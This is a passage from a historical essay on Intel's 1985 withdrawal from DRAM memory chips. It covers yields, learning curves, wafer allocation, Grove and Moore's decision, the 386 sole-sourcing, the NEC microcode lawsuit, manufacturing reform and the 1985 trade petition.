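# Intel's 1985 exit from memory chips as a precedent for technology races

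## How Intel built and lost its memory business, 1970 to 1984

In 1985 the California chipmaker Intel announced that it would stop supplying DRAM, the memory chip it had built its business on, after Japanese firms overtook it. It committed itself to microprocessors instead. Business schools teach the episode as a lesson in adaptation, mostly through a later account by Andrew Grove, who was Intel's president at the time. People now also cite it in arguments about industrial policy and about the contest between the United States and China in AI.

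### Three chips and a way of selling them

The historian Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, credits Intel's engineers with originating DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the EPROM and the microprocessor. DRAM holds the data a computer is working on. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it constantly. An EPROM is a memory chip that keeps its contents without power and that a user can erase and rewrite. A microprocessor puts a computer's central processing unit on a single chip.

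Chipmakers produce them in factories known as fabs. A fab takes a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, and builds the same chip on it many times over. Some of the chips don't work, and the percentage that do is the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips turn out well, so, roughly:

cost per good chip = cost of processing a wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

A fab that doubles its yield halves its unit cost.

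Intel's first big seller was the 1103, a DRAM of about a thousand bits (1K) that it introduced in 1970. The chip was hard to make. In *Inside Intel*, a history of the company, Grove admits to weeks of sleepless nights while he tried to get it into mass production, and an engineer remembers going to the line twice a day to count 1103s one by one. The difficulty also kept competitors out. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *半導体の歴史*, a serial history of semiconductors, the 1103 brought in over 90% of Intel's $23.4 million of sales in 1972, and nobody seriously challenged Intel's lead until 1974. Even Microsystems International, which had paid Intel for the technology, failed when it tried to move to larger wafers, while Intel made the same move and more than doubled its output per wafer.

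Lécuyer describes the general strategy of Intel's founders, Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce. Intel would be first with a complex chip, charge a high price while nobody else could make it, and put the profits into the next one. Once other firms had copied the chip and brought the price down, Intel would drop it.

In the 1970s, Intel's yields routinely ran at 10 to 20%, low even for Silicon Valley, and its production equipment was in use only about a fifth of the time. Its sales still grew from $4.2 million in 1970 to $854.6 million in 1980. When Intel was the only seller of a chip, it could charge customers enough to cover the eight or nine in ten that it threw away.

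Intel's lead in DRAM was hard to keep because one firm's chip does much the same job as another's. In passages from *Only the Paranoid Survive* reprinted by Commoncog, Grove counted about a dozen competitors by the end of the 1970s. He recalled an analyst who scored each new generation of memory like a boxing match, with round two going to Intel, round three to Mostek and round four to Texas Instruments. A blog at the chip-design company Cadence repeats an industry joke that Intel "could not ship an empty package for $5 if they had to." It describes Intel as often first to a new generation and quick to sign up the key customers, but says the company retreated once cheaper high-volume producers arrived.

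### Why Japanese firms could undercut Intel

The cheaper producers were increasingly Japanese. NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba started work on DRAM in 1972, after seeing Intel's 1K chip, according to a later instalment from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2012). They finished developing a 4K chip by 1974 and a 16K chip by 1976, and their exports to the United States rose sharply with the 16K. In June 1983 a newspaper report, *256K RAM chip samples out*, listed six Japanese firms already sending 256K samples to large customers. The four American companies it named as being at an advanced stage of development did not include Intel.

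Lécuyer puts the average yield of Japanese chipmakers in 1986 at about 75%, fifteen points above the American average for similar chips. If processing a wafer cost the same in both countries, that difference alone made a working Japanese chip 20% cheaper. Intel's yields were below the American average. A programme it started in 1980 had doubled them to about 50% by mid-1984.

Intel's engineers began visiting Japanese plants in the fall of 1983, looking for contractors to make the company's older products, and found yields in the 90% range. Compared with Intel's 50%, that would mean a unit cost 44% lower. The comparison probably overstates Intel's disadvantage somewhat, because its 50% is an average over a product line with many new and difficult chips, while several of the plants belonged to second-tier firms, such as Oki and Sanyo, that were bidding for old designs. Intel also left its equipment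 idle most of the time. Better training and maintenance had not raised the rate of use, which was still around 20% in 1984, so Intel was paying for five machines to get the full-time work of one.

Intel's leaders were slow to see this. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Moore, Grove and Noyce attributed Japanese success mostly to advantages outside the factory: government research subsidies, easy access to capital and a home market closed to foreigners. Managers at nearby National Semiconductor had recognised the threat by 1977 and traced it to manufacturing within a few years. Moore heard in the summer of 1980 that Intel's yields were behind, and was shocked when IBM showed him its own numbers. Intel's representative in Tokyo kept reporting how good the Japanese production lines were. "Nobody believed him, including me," said Eugene Flath, who ran component production.

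That said, the outside causes were real. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, draws on earlier work by the economist Douglas Irwin to list them:

- Japanese chipmakers were often large electronics firms with a bank in the same corporate family. They could keep building capacity through a slump, when smaller American firms ran short of credit.
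- Ten Japanese firms made 80% of the country's chips and bought half of those it consumed, and American companies found it hard to sell to them.
- Japan's trade ministry sponsored a joint research programme on very large scale integration (VLSI) from 1976 to 1979. An unsigned website, *The Fab*, puts its budget at about 72 billion yen, some 30 billion of it from the government, with around a hundred engineers on loan from five rival firms to work on the 64K and 256K generations.
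- The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. Capital became expensive for American firms and the dollar rose.

The dollar's rise between 1981 and 1984 lowered Japanese costs in dollars by about 7%, much less than the yield gap did. Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989) gives 221 yen to the dollar in 1981, 248 in 1982, 237 in 1984 and 167 in 1986. A chip that cost 500 yen to make therefore cost $2.26 in 1981, $2.11 in 1984 and $2.99 in 1986. The 1986 figure shows how much a weaker dollar would have protected American producers.

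The two kinds of explanation are largely compatible. Japanese fabs got their yields partly from automation and cleaner plants, which firms with cheap capital could buy sooner.

### What a lead in volume was worth

Volume might have mattered as well. Chipmakers get better at a product as they make more of it, mainly because yields rise, and economists describe the effect with a learning curve:

C = C₁ × E^(−b)

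Here C is the unit cost, E is accumulated experience, C₁ is the cost when E equals 1, and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of E cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated this rate from quarterly shipments by 32 firms over seven generations of DRAM, from 1974 to 1992. Their estimates averaged 20%, which makes b about 0.32.

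If each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%, a rival that has made five times as many chips as Intel has a unit cost about 40% lower. Five times the output is 2.32 doublings, and 0.8^2.32 is about 0.60. Estimates of the reduction per doubling ranged from about 10% to 27% depending on the chip generation, so the gap would range from 22% to 52%.

The calculation assumes that both firms start from the same cost, pay the same for inputs and move down the same curve. It also assumes that a firm learns only from its own output, and this last assumption is wrong. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip made by another firm adds about 0.3 as much to a company's experience as a chip it makes itself, with foreign firms' output counting about as much as that of domestic ones. So a better measure is:

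E = own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output

Suppose Intel has made 3% of all the chips of a generation and a rival has made 15%. If other firms' output counts for 30% as much as a firm's own, Intel's experience is 3 + 0.3 × 97 = 32.1 and the rival's is 15 + 0.3 × 85 = 40.5. The rival has five times the output but only 1.26 times the experience, so the cost gap shrinks from 40% to about 7%. On these numbers, volume alone falls far short of explaining how much Japanese firms could undercut Intel.

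Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, though. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. They also found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster or started from lower costs, which fits poorly with the yields Lécuyer reports. An earlier study they cite, by William Finan and Chris Amundsen, also used a model. It estimated that Japanese and American firms both started the 16K generation in 1978 with yields of about 2%, and that by 1982 yields had reached 39% in Japan and 26% in the United States. Lécuyer's evidence from the plants seems a better guide to whether there was a yield gap. The regressions are more useful for judging how much of that gap production volume alone could have caused.

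The main argument inside Intel for staying in DRAM was that it was the company's technology driver, a high-volume product on which a chipmaker works out manufacturing methods that its other products then use. Moore and others held this view, which was a common one. The industry's trade association called DRAM the "bellwether for the industry" in 1983. Burgelman (2005), in *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, a Stanford teaching case, notes that Intel's management still thought DRAM critical at the end of 1984, although it had played a minor part in the product mix for five years.

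The argument depends on learning carrying over from one product to another, and Irwin and Klenow tested a version of that. Experience with one generation of DRAM meaningfully lowered costs in the next in only two cases out of seven. When the industry went from 16K to 64K, seven firms without experience of the older chip entered the market and five left. If learning carries over so poorly between two generations of DRAM, it seems unlikely to carry over from DRAMs to microprocessors, although they didn't test that step.

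Some evidence supports Moore. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning across generations of EPROMs was pervasive. More recently, Goldberg, Juhász and their co-authors estimated that chipmakers gain from making several products together. One of Irwin and Klenow's two exceptions was the step from 256K to one megabit, the same step Intel faced in 1984.

The idea of a technology driver may well be right for some firms and some generations of chips, but it fit Intel poorly in 1984. With only a few percent of the DRAM market, Intel was gaining very little DRAM experience that it could apply to other chips. If Gruber is right, EPROMs could have served the same purpose, and Intel was a major producer of them. Hatch and Mowery (1998) also weaken the case in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They found that costs fall because engineers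 deliberately work on yields, which Intel's engineers could do on any chip, and that volume alone doesn't lower them.

### How capacity moved out of DRAM

While its leaders still thought of Intel as a memory company, its fabs were making less and less DRAM. The mechanism was an accounting rule. Intel gave scarce factory capacity to the products with the highest margin per wafer start, meaning the profit it expected from each wafer put into production. An invented fab that can start 1,000 wafers a week shows how this works:

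| | DRAM | EPROM | Microprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per wafer | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Yield | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Price per chip | $3 | $9 | $30 |
| Revenue per wafer | $450 | $900 | $1,200 |
| Cost per wafer | $400 | $400 | $500 |
| Margin per wafer start | $50 | $500 | $700 |

Intel allocated wafers to its products in order of profit margin, starting with microprocessors. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 wafers, and customers want 300 wafers' worth of microprocessors and 400 of EPROMs. DRAM gets the remaining 300. If orders for the other two rise to 450 wafers each the next year, DRAM drops to 100. If a price war then cuts the price of DRAM from $3 to $2.50, each DRAM wafer loses $25 and DRAM gets no wafers, even though nobody has decided to leave the memory business.

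During the boom of 1983, with Moore and Grove's support, Flath and Willard Kauffman, the head of fab operations, reserved Intel's capacity for its most advanced and profitable chips and looked for Japanese contractors to make the oldest ones. The flexibility of Intel's factories helped. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, which turns Robert Burgelman's 1994 study of Intel into a simulation, quotes his observation that fabs could at first switch "fairly easily" from DRAM to EPROMs or microprocessors. Burgelman acknowledged that Intel might just have been lucky in this.

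Intel's rule for allocating wafers counted the current profit on each wafer but left out the value of the experience gained from making it. In Irwin and Klenow's model, the true cost of a chip is its current cost minus the later savings that this experience brings, so a firm can sensibly sell a young product below current cost. Each wafer Intel gave to another product also slowed DRAM's progress down the learning curve, which made DRAM look worse at the next comparison. The omission probably cost Intel little, because so much of the learning spread between firms and so little carried over to the next generation of chips.

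Estimates of Intel's decline in the DRAM market differ. *History*, from findvalue23's investment newsletter, puts its share at 83% in 1974 and 1.3% in 1984. *Intel's Fall From Grace*, by the strategy scholar Rumelt, gives over 80% in the 1970s and 2 to 3% by 1984, while Cadence gives 4 to 5% through the upturn that ended that year. These figures may be consistent if they were calculated differently. A share of chips sold can be quite different from a share of bits or revenue, especially for a firm that sells many older, smaller memories, and the market total depends on whether it includes companies like IBM that made DRAM for their own computers. It isn't clear how each source calculated its figure, so together they support only a fall from over four-fifths of the market to between 1% and 5% in about ten years.

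The figures for Intel's own sales are more certain. By 1984, DRAM made up about 5% of the company's revenue, or roughly $80 million out of $1.62 billion, and Intel was consistently selling it at a loss. That year, Moore and Grove decided not to put a new one-megabit DRAM into production.

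## The decision to leave, 1984 to 1986

Lécuyer dates the one-megabit decision to November 1984 and says Moore and Grove stopped investing in DRAM technology at the same time. Grove's own account puts the turning point in the middle of 1985, and most retellings follow him. The main dates are:

- November 1984: Moore and Grove decide against producing the one-megabit DRAM. The chip boom has just collapsed.
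- Mid-1985: Moore and Grove have the conversation that Grove later described as the moment of decision.
- 10 October 1985: Intel announces its withdrawal from DRAM, according to a company timeline that The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0* quotes. A week later it announces the 386, its new microprocessor.
- 1986: Intel finishes leaving DRAM around the middle of the year, by Grove's reckoning. It goes on closing plants and cutting jobs.

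Intel explained its decision in a farewell letter, which TrendForce's *Intel and Memory* (2026) quotes. 256K DRAMs were selling for less than $3, and Intel thought it unlikely that denser chips would earn an acceptable profit. It expected "substantial losses" to continue through 1985 and beyond.

### The conversation

Grove described the decision in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), and SKMurphy's *Andrew Grove on Recognizing Reality* reprints the central passage. By mid-1985 Intel's managers had been arguing about memory for most of a year. Some wanted to build a gigantic factory just for memory chips and compete directly with the Japanese. Others hoped to develop a technology that Japanese firms couldn't match, or special-purpose memories that would sell at a premium. Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board fired them both. "He would get us out of memories,"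 Moore said at once. Grove suggested that they "walk out the door, come back and do it ourselves."

He then could hardly say it to anyone else. "Intel equaled memories in all of our minds," he wrote, and he kept hedging when colleagues asked. Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* reprints more of the chapter, including an account of a dinner at another Intel site where a manager asked whether Grove could conceive of Intel without a memory business. Grove swallowed hard and said he guessed he could, and "all hell broke loose." The managers objected that DRAM was the company's technology driver and that customers wanted a supplier with a full range of products.

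The head of the memory business couldn't accept the exit even after months of discussion, and moved to another job. Grove told the new head to get Intel out of memory. He stopped research on new products but persuaded Grove to let the group finish work already under way, so Intel kept paying to develop a product that both men knew it had no plans to sell. When the sales force told customers about the exit, most had already arranged other suppliers, and some remarked that Intel had taken a long time.

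That is a lot to fit between mid-1985 and 10 October, so either the conversation took place earlier than Grove remembered, or part of the struggle came after the announcement. The product Intel kept developing may well have been the one-megabit DRAM itself. If so, Lécuyer slightly oversimplifies in stating that investment stopped in November 1984.

Grove called what Intel went through a strategic inflection point. Tedlow (2005), in *The education of Andy Grove*, quotes him defining this as a period when the basic conditions of a company's business "are about to change." *Strategic Dissonance* (1996), an article Grove wrote with Burgelman, traces such points to changes in an industry's dynamics, its winning strategies or its dominant technologies. It describes two kinds of mismatch that result, one between what it takes to compete and what the firm is good at, and the other between the strategy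 top managers state and what the firm does.

Intel had both mismatches. Competition in DRAM had come to depend on yield and cost, while Intel was good at making chips that nobody else could make yet. Its leaders still called it a memory company, though most of its factories were making other products.

The concept is much easier to apply in hindsight, though. Intel had lost earlier generations of DRAM to Mostek and Texas Instruments without concluding that the fundamentals had changed. And a gap between strategy and action doesn't show which of the two is wrong, because a factory can drift away from a good strategy. Grove admitted that even the word "point" was misleading, since he counted three years from the slump of mid-1984 to Intel's return to profit.

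### Who took Intel out of DRAM

Burgelman's 1994 study mainly credits middle managers for the exit. As Lécuyer summarises it, they in effect chose to leave DRAM in 1983 and 1984, when they gave factory capacity to microprocessors, and Moore and Grove endorsed the choice later. Grove came to much the same view. In the passages that Commoncog reprints, he credits the production planners and finance staff who sat through "endless production allocation meetings" and moved wafers to the more profitable lines. He writes that by the time of the exit decision, only one of Intel's eight fabs was producing memories.

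Grove may have learned part of this history from Burgelman, so his agreement isn't fully independent confirmation. According to Tedlow, the two were already teaching a Stanford class together in 1991, and Grove's book came out two years after Burgelman's study. But Grove is more believable because he was giving others credit for the most admired decision of his career.

Lécuyer attributes the November 1984 decision to Moore and Grove, citing a 1989 talk by Grove, interviews with Moore, Intel's 1985 annual report and a biography of Moore. These sources are good evidence of what the two men decided, but weaker evidence of how much choice the planners had left them, because they come mostly from the top of the company.

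The two accounts can be reconciled. Planners controlled wafer allocation, so they could shrink DRAM output month by month under the margin rule, but they couldn't cancel the next chip, reassign its developers or tell customers that Intel was leaving. Burgelman sets his Stanford teaching case at the end of 1984, with top management deciding whether to exit, which fits Lécuyer's date. *A process model of strategic business exit* (Burgelman, 1996) also assigns different roles in the exit to different levels of management.

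The planners were applying a policy that Moore and Grove had backed, though neither man had foreseen its result. Calling the exit a middle-management decision therefore overstates the planners' role.

The November decision probably mattered more than the conversation in 1985. Each generation of DRAM replaces the last within a few years, so a company that doesn't produce the next one is leaving the business, even if it hasn't acknowledged it. According to Intel's illustrated history, the company had announced its 256K chips only in 1984, and without a successor they would have sustained the business for a few years at most.

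In 1985, Intel still had to announce that it was leaving memory chips and move its memory developers to more useful work. They worked in a new building in Oregon, while the microprocessor designers had a corner of a production plant. Grove flew to Oregon and gave the developers a speech on the theme "Welcome to the mainstream," by which he meant microprocessors. They took it better than he had expected. They had seen the exit coming before he had, and some were relieved to stop working on something the company only half supported.

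### What nearly sank the company

Intel came close to disaster, but DRAM was too small a part of its business to have been the main cause. The popular version, in which losses on DRAM nearly bankrupted Intel and leaving DRAM saved it, overstates DRAM's role.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.62 billion | about $1.36 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Net profit or loss | $198 million | under $2 million | –$173 million |

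DRAM brought in roughly $80 million in 1984, and Intel's $198 million profit that year already reflected any DRAM losses. For DRAM losses to explain the $371 million fall in profit by 1986, they would have had to grow by more than four times DRAM's 1984 revenue. Intel's total revenue fell by about $360 million over the same two years, and losing all DRAM sales would account for less than a quarter of that.

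The largest losses also came late. The July 1986 Los Angeles Times report *Intel Reports $20-Million Loss in 2nd Quarter* puts the loss for the first half of that year at $42.5 million, so about $130 million of the year's $173 million loss came in the second half, after Intel had left DRAM. Some of that may have been the cost of closing plants.

The bigger problem was EPROMs, which had been Intel's most profitable line. Trouble at a new fab in Albuquerque had left Intel short of them during the boom, and NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi had filled the orders. In the fall of 1984 Japanese firms started cutting EPROM prices, which by Lécuyer's account fell 90% in nine months. Intel matched the cuts to keep its customers. Its most advanced EPROM sold for $30 at the start of the price war and around $3 a year later, well below what it cost to make.

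The Hitachi sales flyer often cited in accounts of the DRAM exit comes from this price war. An Intel employee in Denver found it in May 1985. In it, Hitachi told its salesmen to look for customers using Intel chips, quote 10% below Intel's price, and go down another 10% whenever Intel responded, ending with "Don't quit until you win!" Grove's book mentions the flyer among Intel's troubles with memory chips, and Grove generally uses "memories" to mean DRAM, so readers can easily assume the flyer was about DRAM. Bringing a $30 chip down to $3 takes about 22 successive cuts of 10%, and most of the fall had probably happened by May, so the flyer is better evidence of how Hitachi was competing than of what started the collapse. It did prompt Intel to compare Japanese prices with production costs, which led to a dumping petition that October.

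Meanwhile the computer industry had gone into a slump. In its 1985 annual report, Intel explained that customers had ordered heavily during the shortage and now had too much inventory. Microprocessors made up about a third of Intel's sales. Intel had licensed NEC to make them when it couldn't meet demand, and NEC was now undercutting Intel.

Intel had also expanded at the wrong moment. In their letter to shareholders for 1986, reprinted in the blogger KG's *Letter #15*, Moore and Grove reported that capital spending had risen 168% in 1984, to $388 million. They admitted that Intel had the overheads of a company with $2–3 billion in sales when it was becoming one with $1.0–1.5 billion.

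Accounts of Intel's losses and job cuts differ. Lécuyer gives a 1986 loss of $200 million. Tedlow gives a loss of more than $180 million and says some 8,000 people were fired that year. Intel's 1987 annual report put the 1986 loss at $173 million. The shareholder letter reports 7,200 jobs lost over two years, including people who left and weren't replaced. The larger loss figures may come from rounding or a different measure of loss, but the official figures seem the safest to use.

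In 1985 Intel laid people off, cut salaries and made staff take unpaid time off. It closed eight plants in 1985 and 1986. The first to close included a Santa Clara assembly plant, a Santa Cruz testing operation and two fabs, one in Silicon Valley and one in Aloha, Oregon. Large assembly plants in Puerto Rico and Barbados followed in 1986.

Moore and Grove chose to stay in EPROMs throughout this period. In its 1986 report Intel described its gains in EPROM market share over the previous two years as "an expensive but necessary victory." EPROMs were Intel's highest-volume chips, and it needed them to develop its manufacturing processes. So Moore and Grove still believed in having a technology driver, but they had decided that EPROMs could replace DRAM in that role.

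### The plant Intel didn't build

Rumelt thinks Intel had a reasonable alternative. Some of its engineers suggested building a modern, low-overhead plant for about $100 million to make one-megabit DRAMs to the world's highest standards. He thinks the plant would have kept Intel at the forefront of manufacturing efficiency, though he doesn't claim it would have made much money. He thinks Intel turned the idea down partly because the management theory of the time taught firms to compete on technology rather than cost.

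He also questions how Grove measured DRAM's losses. Direct costs are those a company pays only because it makes a particular product. Fully allocated costs add that product's share of overhead, such as headquarters and general research. Suppose DRAM brings in $80 million and has $70 million in direct costs and $30 million in allocated overhead. It loses $20 million on fully allocated costs, but still contributes $10 million toward the overhead. If Intel drops DRAM and the overhead stays, the company's profit falls by $10 million.

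Rumelt says that DRAM revenue covered direct costs in most years. That is compatible with Lécuyer's statement that Intel consistently sold DRAM at a loss, if Lécuyer is also counting overhead.

The right measure depends on what else the factory could make. In the 1983 boom, each DRAM wafer displaced a more profitable one, so covering direct costs wasn't enough. By 1985 Intel had spare capacity, and the direct-cost figure was more relevant. But Intel was also closing plants and cutting staff, so it could eliminate much of the overhead. Rumelt's accounting point is a decent argument for continuing to sell existing DRAMs through the slump, but a weaker one for building the new plant, because the $100 million would itself have been a direct cost of staying.

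That was about a quarter of Intel's capital spending in 1984 and nearly half of the $210 million it invested in capital equipment in 1985 and 1986 combined. It was also as much as Intel spent developing the 386 and its supporting products, by The Chip Letter's figure.

The plant would also have faced strong competition. AT&T began making one-megabit chips in September 1985, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Begins Production of 'Megachip'*, four Japanese rivals were thought to be level with AT&T or ahead of it. Intel would have been building a world-class DRAM plant before it could run an ordinary one well. Its average yield was about 50%, and its equipment stood idle most of the time.

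The yen's rise and the 1986 trade agreement's price floors would have helped, but Moore and Grove couldn't have counted on either when they cancelled the chip in 1984. The plant looks like a poor investment for Intel. It is harder to judge what the manufacturing skill would have been worth, and the revolving-door question doesn't help with that.

### The revolving-door question as a method

Drawing a general lesson from the episode, Grove wrote that managers need "an outsider's intellectual objectivity" if they want to keep their jobs when the basics of their business change. SKMurphy compares Grove's question with one from the management writer Peter Drucker, who wanted companies to ask, while they were still successful, whether they would enter their business now if they weren't already in it.

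Drucker's question is biased towards leaving, because a firm entering a business has to pay for factories, staff and customers that an existing producer already has. Grove's imaginary chief executive inherits all of these, which makes Grove's question the fairer test. But it is biased too, because a real newcomer can blame the losses on his predecessors and take credit for the recovery, so he may be too ready to cut.

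Julia Galef uses the Intel story in *The Scout Mindset* (2021) to introduce her outsider test, in which you imagine someone else stepping into your position and ask what they would do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Galef had learned that simply telling people to avoid confirmation bias doesn't work, and her book focuses on emotion and identity instead. Intel is a good example for that purpose, since its managers had plenty of evidence about DRAM but resisted it because they thought of Intel as the memory company.

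Moore could quickly answer Grove's question about what a new chief executive would do because he already knew the answer. Intel had a few percent of the DRAM market and no plans to produce the next generation, and the 386 was nearly ready. Imagining a successor let the two men say what they already believed. It gave them no new information about DRAM or the alternatives, and it removed their attachment to the business only briefly, as Grove's months of hedging showed.

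In the middle of 1985 Intel was also losing money on EPROMs, because Japanese firms had driven prices below cost, and a newly appointed chief executive might well have wanted to get out of those too. Moore and Grove stayed because Intel had a strong position in the EPROM market and needed a high-volume chip on which to develop its processes. Even so, the decision was close. By the end of 1986 the business was barely profitable and Japanese firms dominated it, according to Lécuyer.

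Grove later nearly made the opposite mistake. Around 1991 he was deciding whether Intel should stay with its established microprocessor design or move to RISC, a simpler approach that engineers across the industry admired. According to Tedlow, two colleagues, Craig Kinnie and Dennis Carter, talked him out of the switch by arguing that it would cut short one of the most profitable franchises in business and put Intel's competitors on an equal footing. Grove told Tedlow that he had almost walked away from a business worth billions because the elegance of a new product had seduced him. An outsider with no attachment to Intel's past could easily have made the same mistake.

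## What brought Intel back, 1985 to 1992

Leaving DRAM freed some good engineers, but it brought in no new revenue, and Intel's worst half-year came afterwards. The recovery had other causes. Intel stopped sharing its microprocessor designs and learned to run its factories about as well as Japanese firms ran theirs. US trade policy and a stronger yen eased some of the pressure on prices, and from 1987 demand for personal computers grew quickly.

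### Keeping the 386 in-house

In the early 1980s a chipmaker with a new microprocessor normally had to license at least one other firm, called a second source, to make it. A computer maker designs its machine around one processor, so if the only supplier has trouble at its factory, the computer maker has nothing to ship. A second source also keeps the price down. IBM used Intel's processor in its personal computer, and Tedlow says IBM had long insisted, for both reasons, that Intel license its designs.

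The licensees then competed with Intel for orders. Moore admitted in the 1986 annual report that Intel had "lost control over a generation of products" by licensing so widely. When Intel launched the 386 in October 1985, it refused to license the chip to anyone.

The refusal risked angering IBM, Intel's biggest customer and biggest shareholder. IBM had earlier bought a large stake to support a supplier it thought shaky. At first IBM built no computers around the 386, but its rival Compaq did. IBM could then no longer keep the chip off the market by refusing to buy it, and if it held out, it would be selling slower machines than Compaq. Lécuyer adds that early customers like Compaq were fairly small and depended on the chip, so they had little power to demand a second source.

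IBM eventually agreed, and negotiated the right to make some of the 386s it needed in its own factories. This made IBM a second manufacturer, but the deal covered chips for IBM's own use and didn't create another competitor on price.

### The NEC lawsuit

Intel was also trying in court to regain control of its older processors. NEC, one of its licensees, had released its own V-series chips, which were faster than the Intel 8086 and 8088 they competed with. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the built-in instructions that control how the chip's circuits carry out a program's commands.

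Accounts of who won differ. Lécuyer writes that the court decided in Intel's favour, and Time's *Whose Chip Is It, Anyway?* reported that the judge had upheld Intel's copyright. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* gives a fuller account of the 1989 ruling, in which Judge William Gray decided three things:

- Copyright law can protect microcode, because microcode is a computer program.
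- NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright.
- Intel had forfeited its copyright in the 8086 and 8088 microcode anyway, because some of its licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice.

Tech Monitor reported the same findings and added that other firms could still make chips that did the same job, though they would probably have to show that their code was substantially different and that their engineers hadn't seen the original.

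So NEC won the case, but the ruling gave Intel a principle that could protect its later chips. Some of the confusion may date from 1986, when an earlier judge ruled that copyright covered microcode but did not decide whether NEC had infringed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chip 'Microcode' Covered by Copyright, Judge Rules* (1986) reported.

Licensing had hurt Intel here as well, because its licensees had left off the copyright notices. But the lawsuit helped Intel commercially even though Intel lost. According to Lécuyer, it discouraged American computer makers from buying NEC's processors throughout the more than four years before Gray ruled. By then Intel no longer sold many 8086s or 8088s.

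Intel's hold on the 386 had weakened by 1991. AMD, a former partner, sold more than two million 386s that year using Intel's microcode, according to The Independent's *Intel wins chip copyright case*. By then Intel had a successor, the 486, and a 1992 ruling on Intel's microcode delayed AMD's version of it.

### Rebuilding the factories

Moore and Grove had replaced the heads of manufacturing by the start of 1985. They put Craig Barrett, a former Stanford materials scientist, in charge of the fabs, and six months later in charge of all production. They told him to halve manufacturing costs in 1985 and again in 1986.

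The fastest savings came from closing plants and laying off nearly 5,000 operators, more than a fifth of the workforce. Closing the worst plants improves a company's average without making any remaining plant better, though, and Barrett also had to change how those plants worked. Intel's manufacturing contracts with Oki and Sanyo helped, because in 1985 and 1986 its engineers could spend long periods in the two firms' factories studying the equipment and procedures. Barrett's main changes were:

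- **Cleanliness.** Intel's engineers used to find a type of defect, prove that it lowered yields, and only then remove its source. Japanese plants simply cleaned everything, including the chemicals and gas lines, and Intel started doing the same.
- **Statistical process control.** Engineers measure each step and work out how much the readings normally vary. If a layer of material is usually 97 to 103 units thick and a reading comes in at 105, they look for the cause before the line turns out a batch of bad chips. Some Intel fabs already did this, and in 1986 and 1987 Barrett required it everywhere.
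- **Maintenance.** Intel had the equipment makers service their own machines. It paid them a bonus if a machine ran for more than an agreed share of the time, and less if it fell short.
- **Automation.** Intel spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, starting with robots and vehicles that carried wafers between machines. Operators make mistakes and bring in dirt, so automation raised yields as well as saving labour.

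Intel also changed how it moved new processes into production. Its development engineers had always worked on the factory lines, which was quick, but in the 1983 boom they and the production staff fought over the same machines. Processes went into production before they were ready, and yields were low. When Intel closed its DRAM fab in Oregon, two development managers, Gerhard Parker and Richard Pashley, proposed turning it into a plant that would run each new microprocessor process at large scale until it worked well.

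The factories then had to "copy exactly." For the 486, a fab in Arizona bought the same equipment as the Oregon plant, with the same options, and matched even the length of the pipe connections. A company-wide board had to approve any change to the process, and every fab then adopted it at the same time. Yields can depend on details that nobody realises are important, and copying everything avoids having to work out which ones matter. Production engineers complained loudly, because their job had been to improve yields and now it was to reproduce someone else's process, and some resigned. But new plants, which had taken about two years to match the development line's yields, now did so almost at once.

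Lécuyer argues that "copy exactly" helped Intel avoid licensing its processors, because several identical fabs could back each other up. The timing suggests a slightly weaker claim, since Intel refused to license the 386 in 1985 and "copy exactly" matured only in the late 1980s. Intel took on the risk of being the only supplier before its factories were reliable enough to justify it.

| | Mid-1980s | Early 1990s |
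|---|---|---|
| Average yield | about 50% | over 80% |
| Share of time equipment was in use | 20% | 60% |
| Sales per employee | $69,000 | $232,000 |

Intel's machines were used three times as much and yields were 1.6 times as high, so each machine would have produced about 4.8 times as many good chips if chips per wafer and machine speed had stayed the same. This is broadly consistent with the fourfold rise in plant productivity that Lécuyer reports between 1985 and 1989. Sales per employee is a weaker measure of manufacturing, because Intel could charge more for a processor that nobody else sold. Lécuyer concludes that by the early 1990s Intel's factories were on a par with those of NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu.

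He calls the reform a necessary condition for Intel's comeback, though not its only cause. One reason to doubt that it was necessary is that Intel had prospered in the 1970s despite very low yields, because it was often the only seller. It also returned to profit in 1987, when much of the reform was unfinished. But Intel sold far more chips in the early 1990s, and with its old yields and idle machines it would have needed nearly five times as much equipment to make them. Intel probably could not have grown as large as it did without the reform, but it is less clear that it needed the reform to survive.

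### Petitions, price floors and tariffs

American chipmakers had lobbied Washington for years through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which Intel and four other firms founded in 1977. On 14 June 1985 the association filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Its main evidence was that American firms had 83% of their home market and 55% of Europe's, but only 11% of Japan's.

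Irwin (1996) reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that government economists found the case weak. The petition didn't identify any current Japanese policy that kept foreign chips out. Japanese electronics firms also made many chips for their own use, as IBM did, and excluding those chips, the foreign share of the market was already close to 20%. Irwin isn't neutral, since he worked at the Council of Economic Advisers, one of the sceptical agencies, in 1986 and 1987. However, the association itself supplied the 20% figure.

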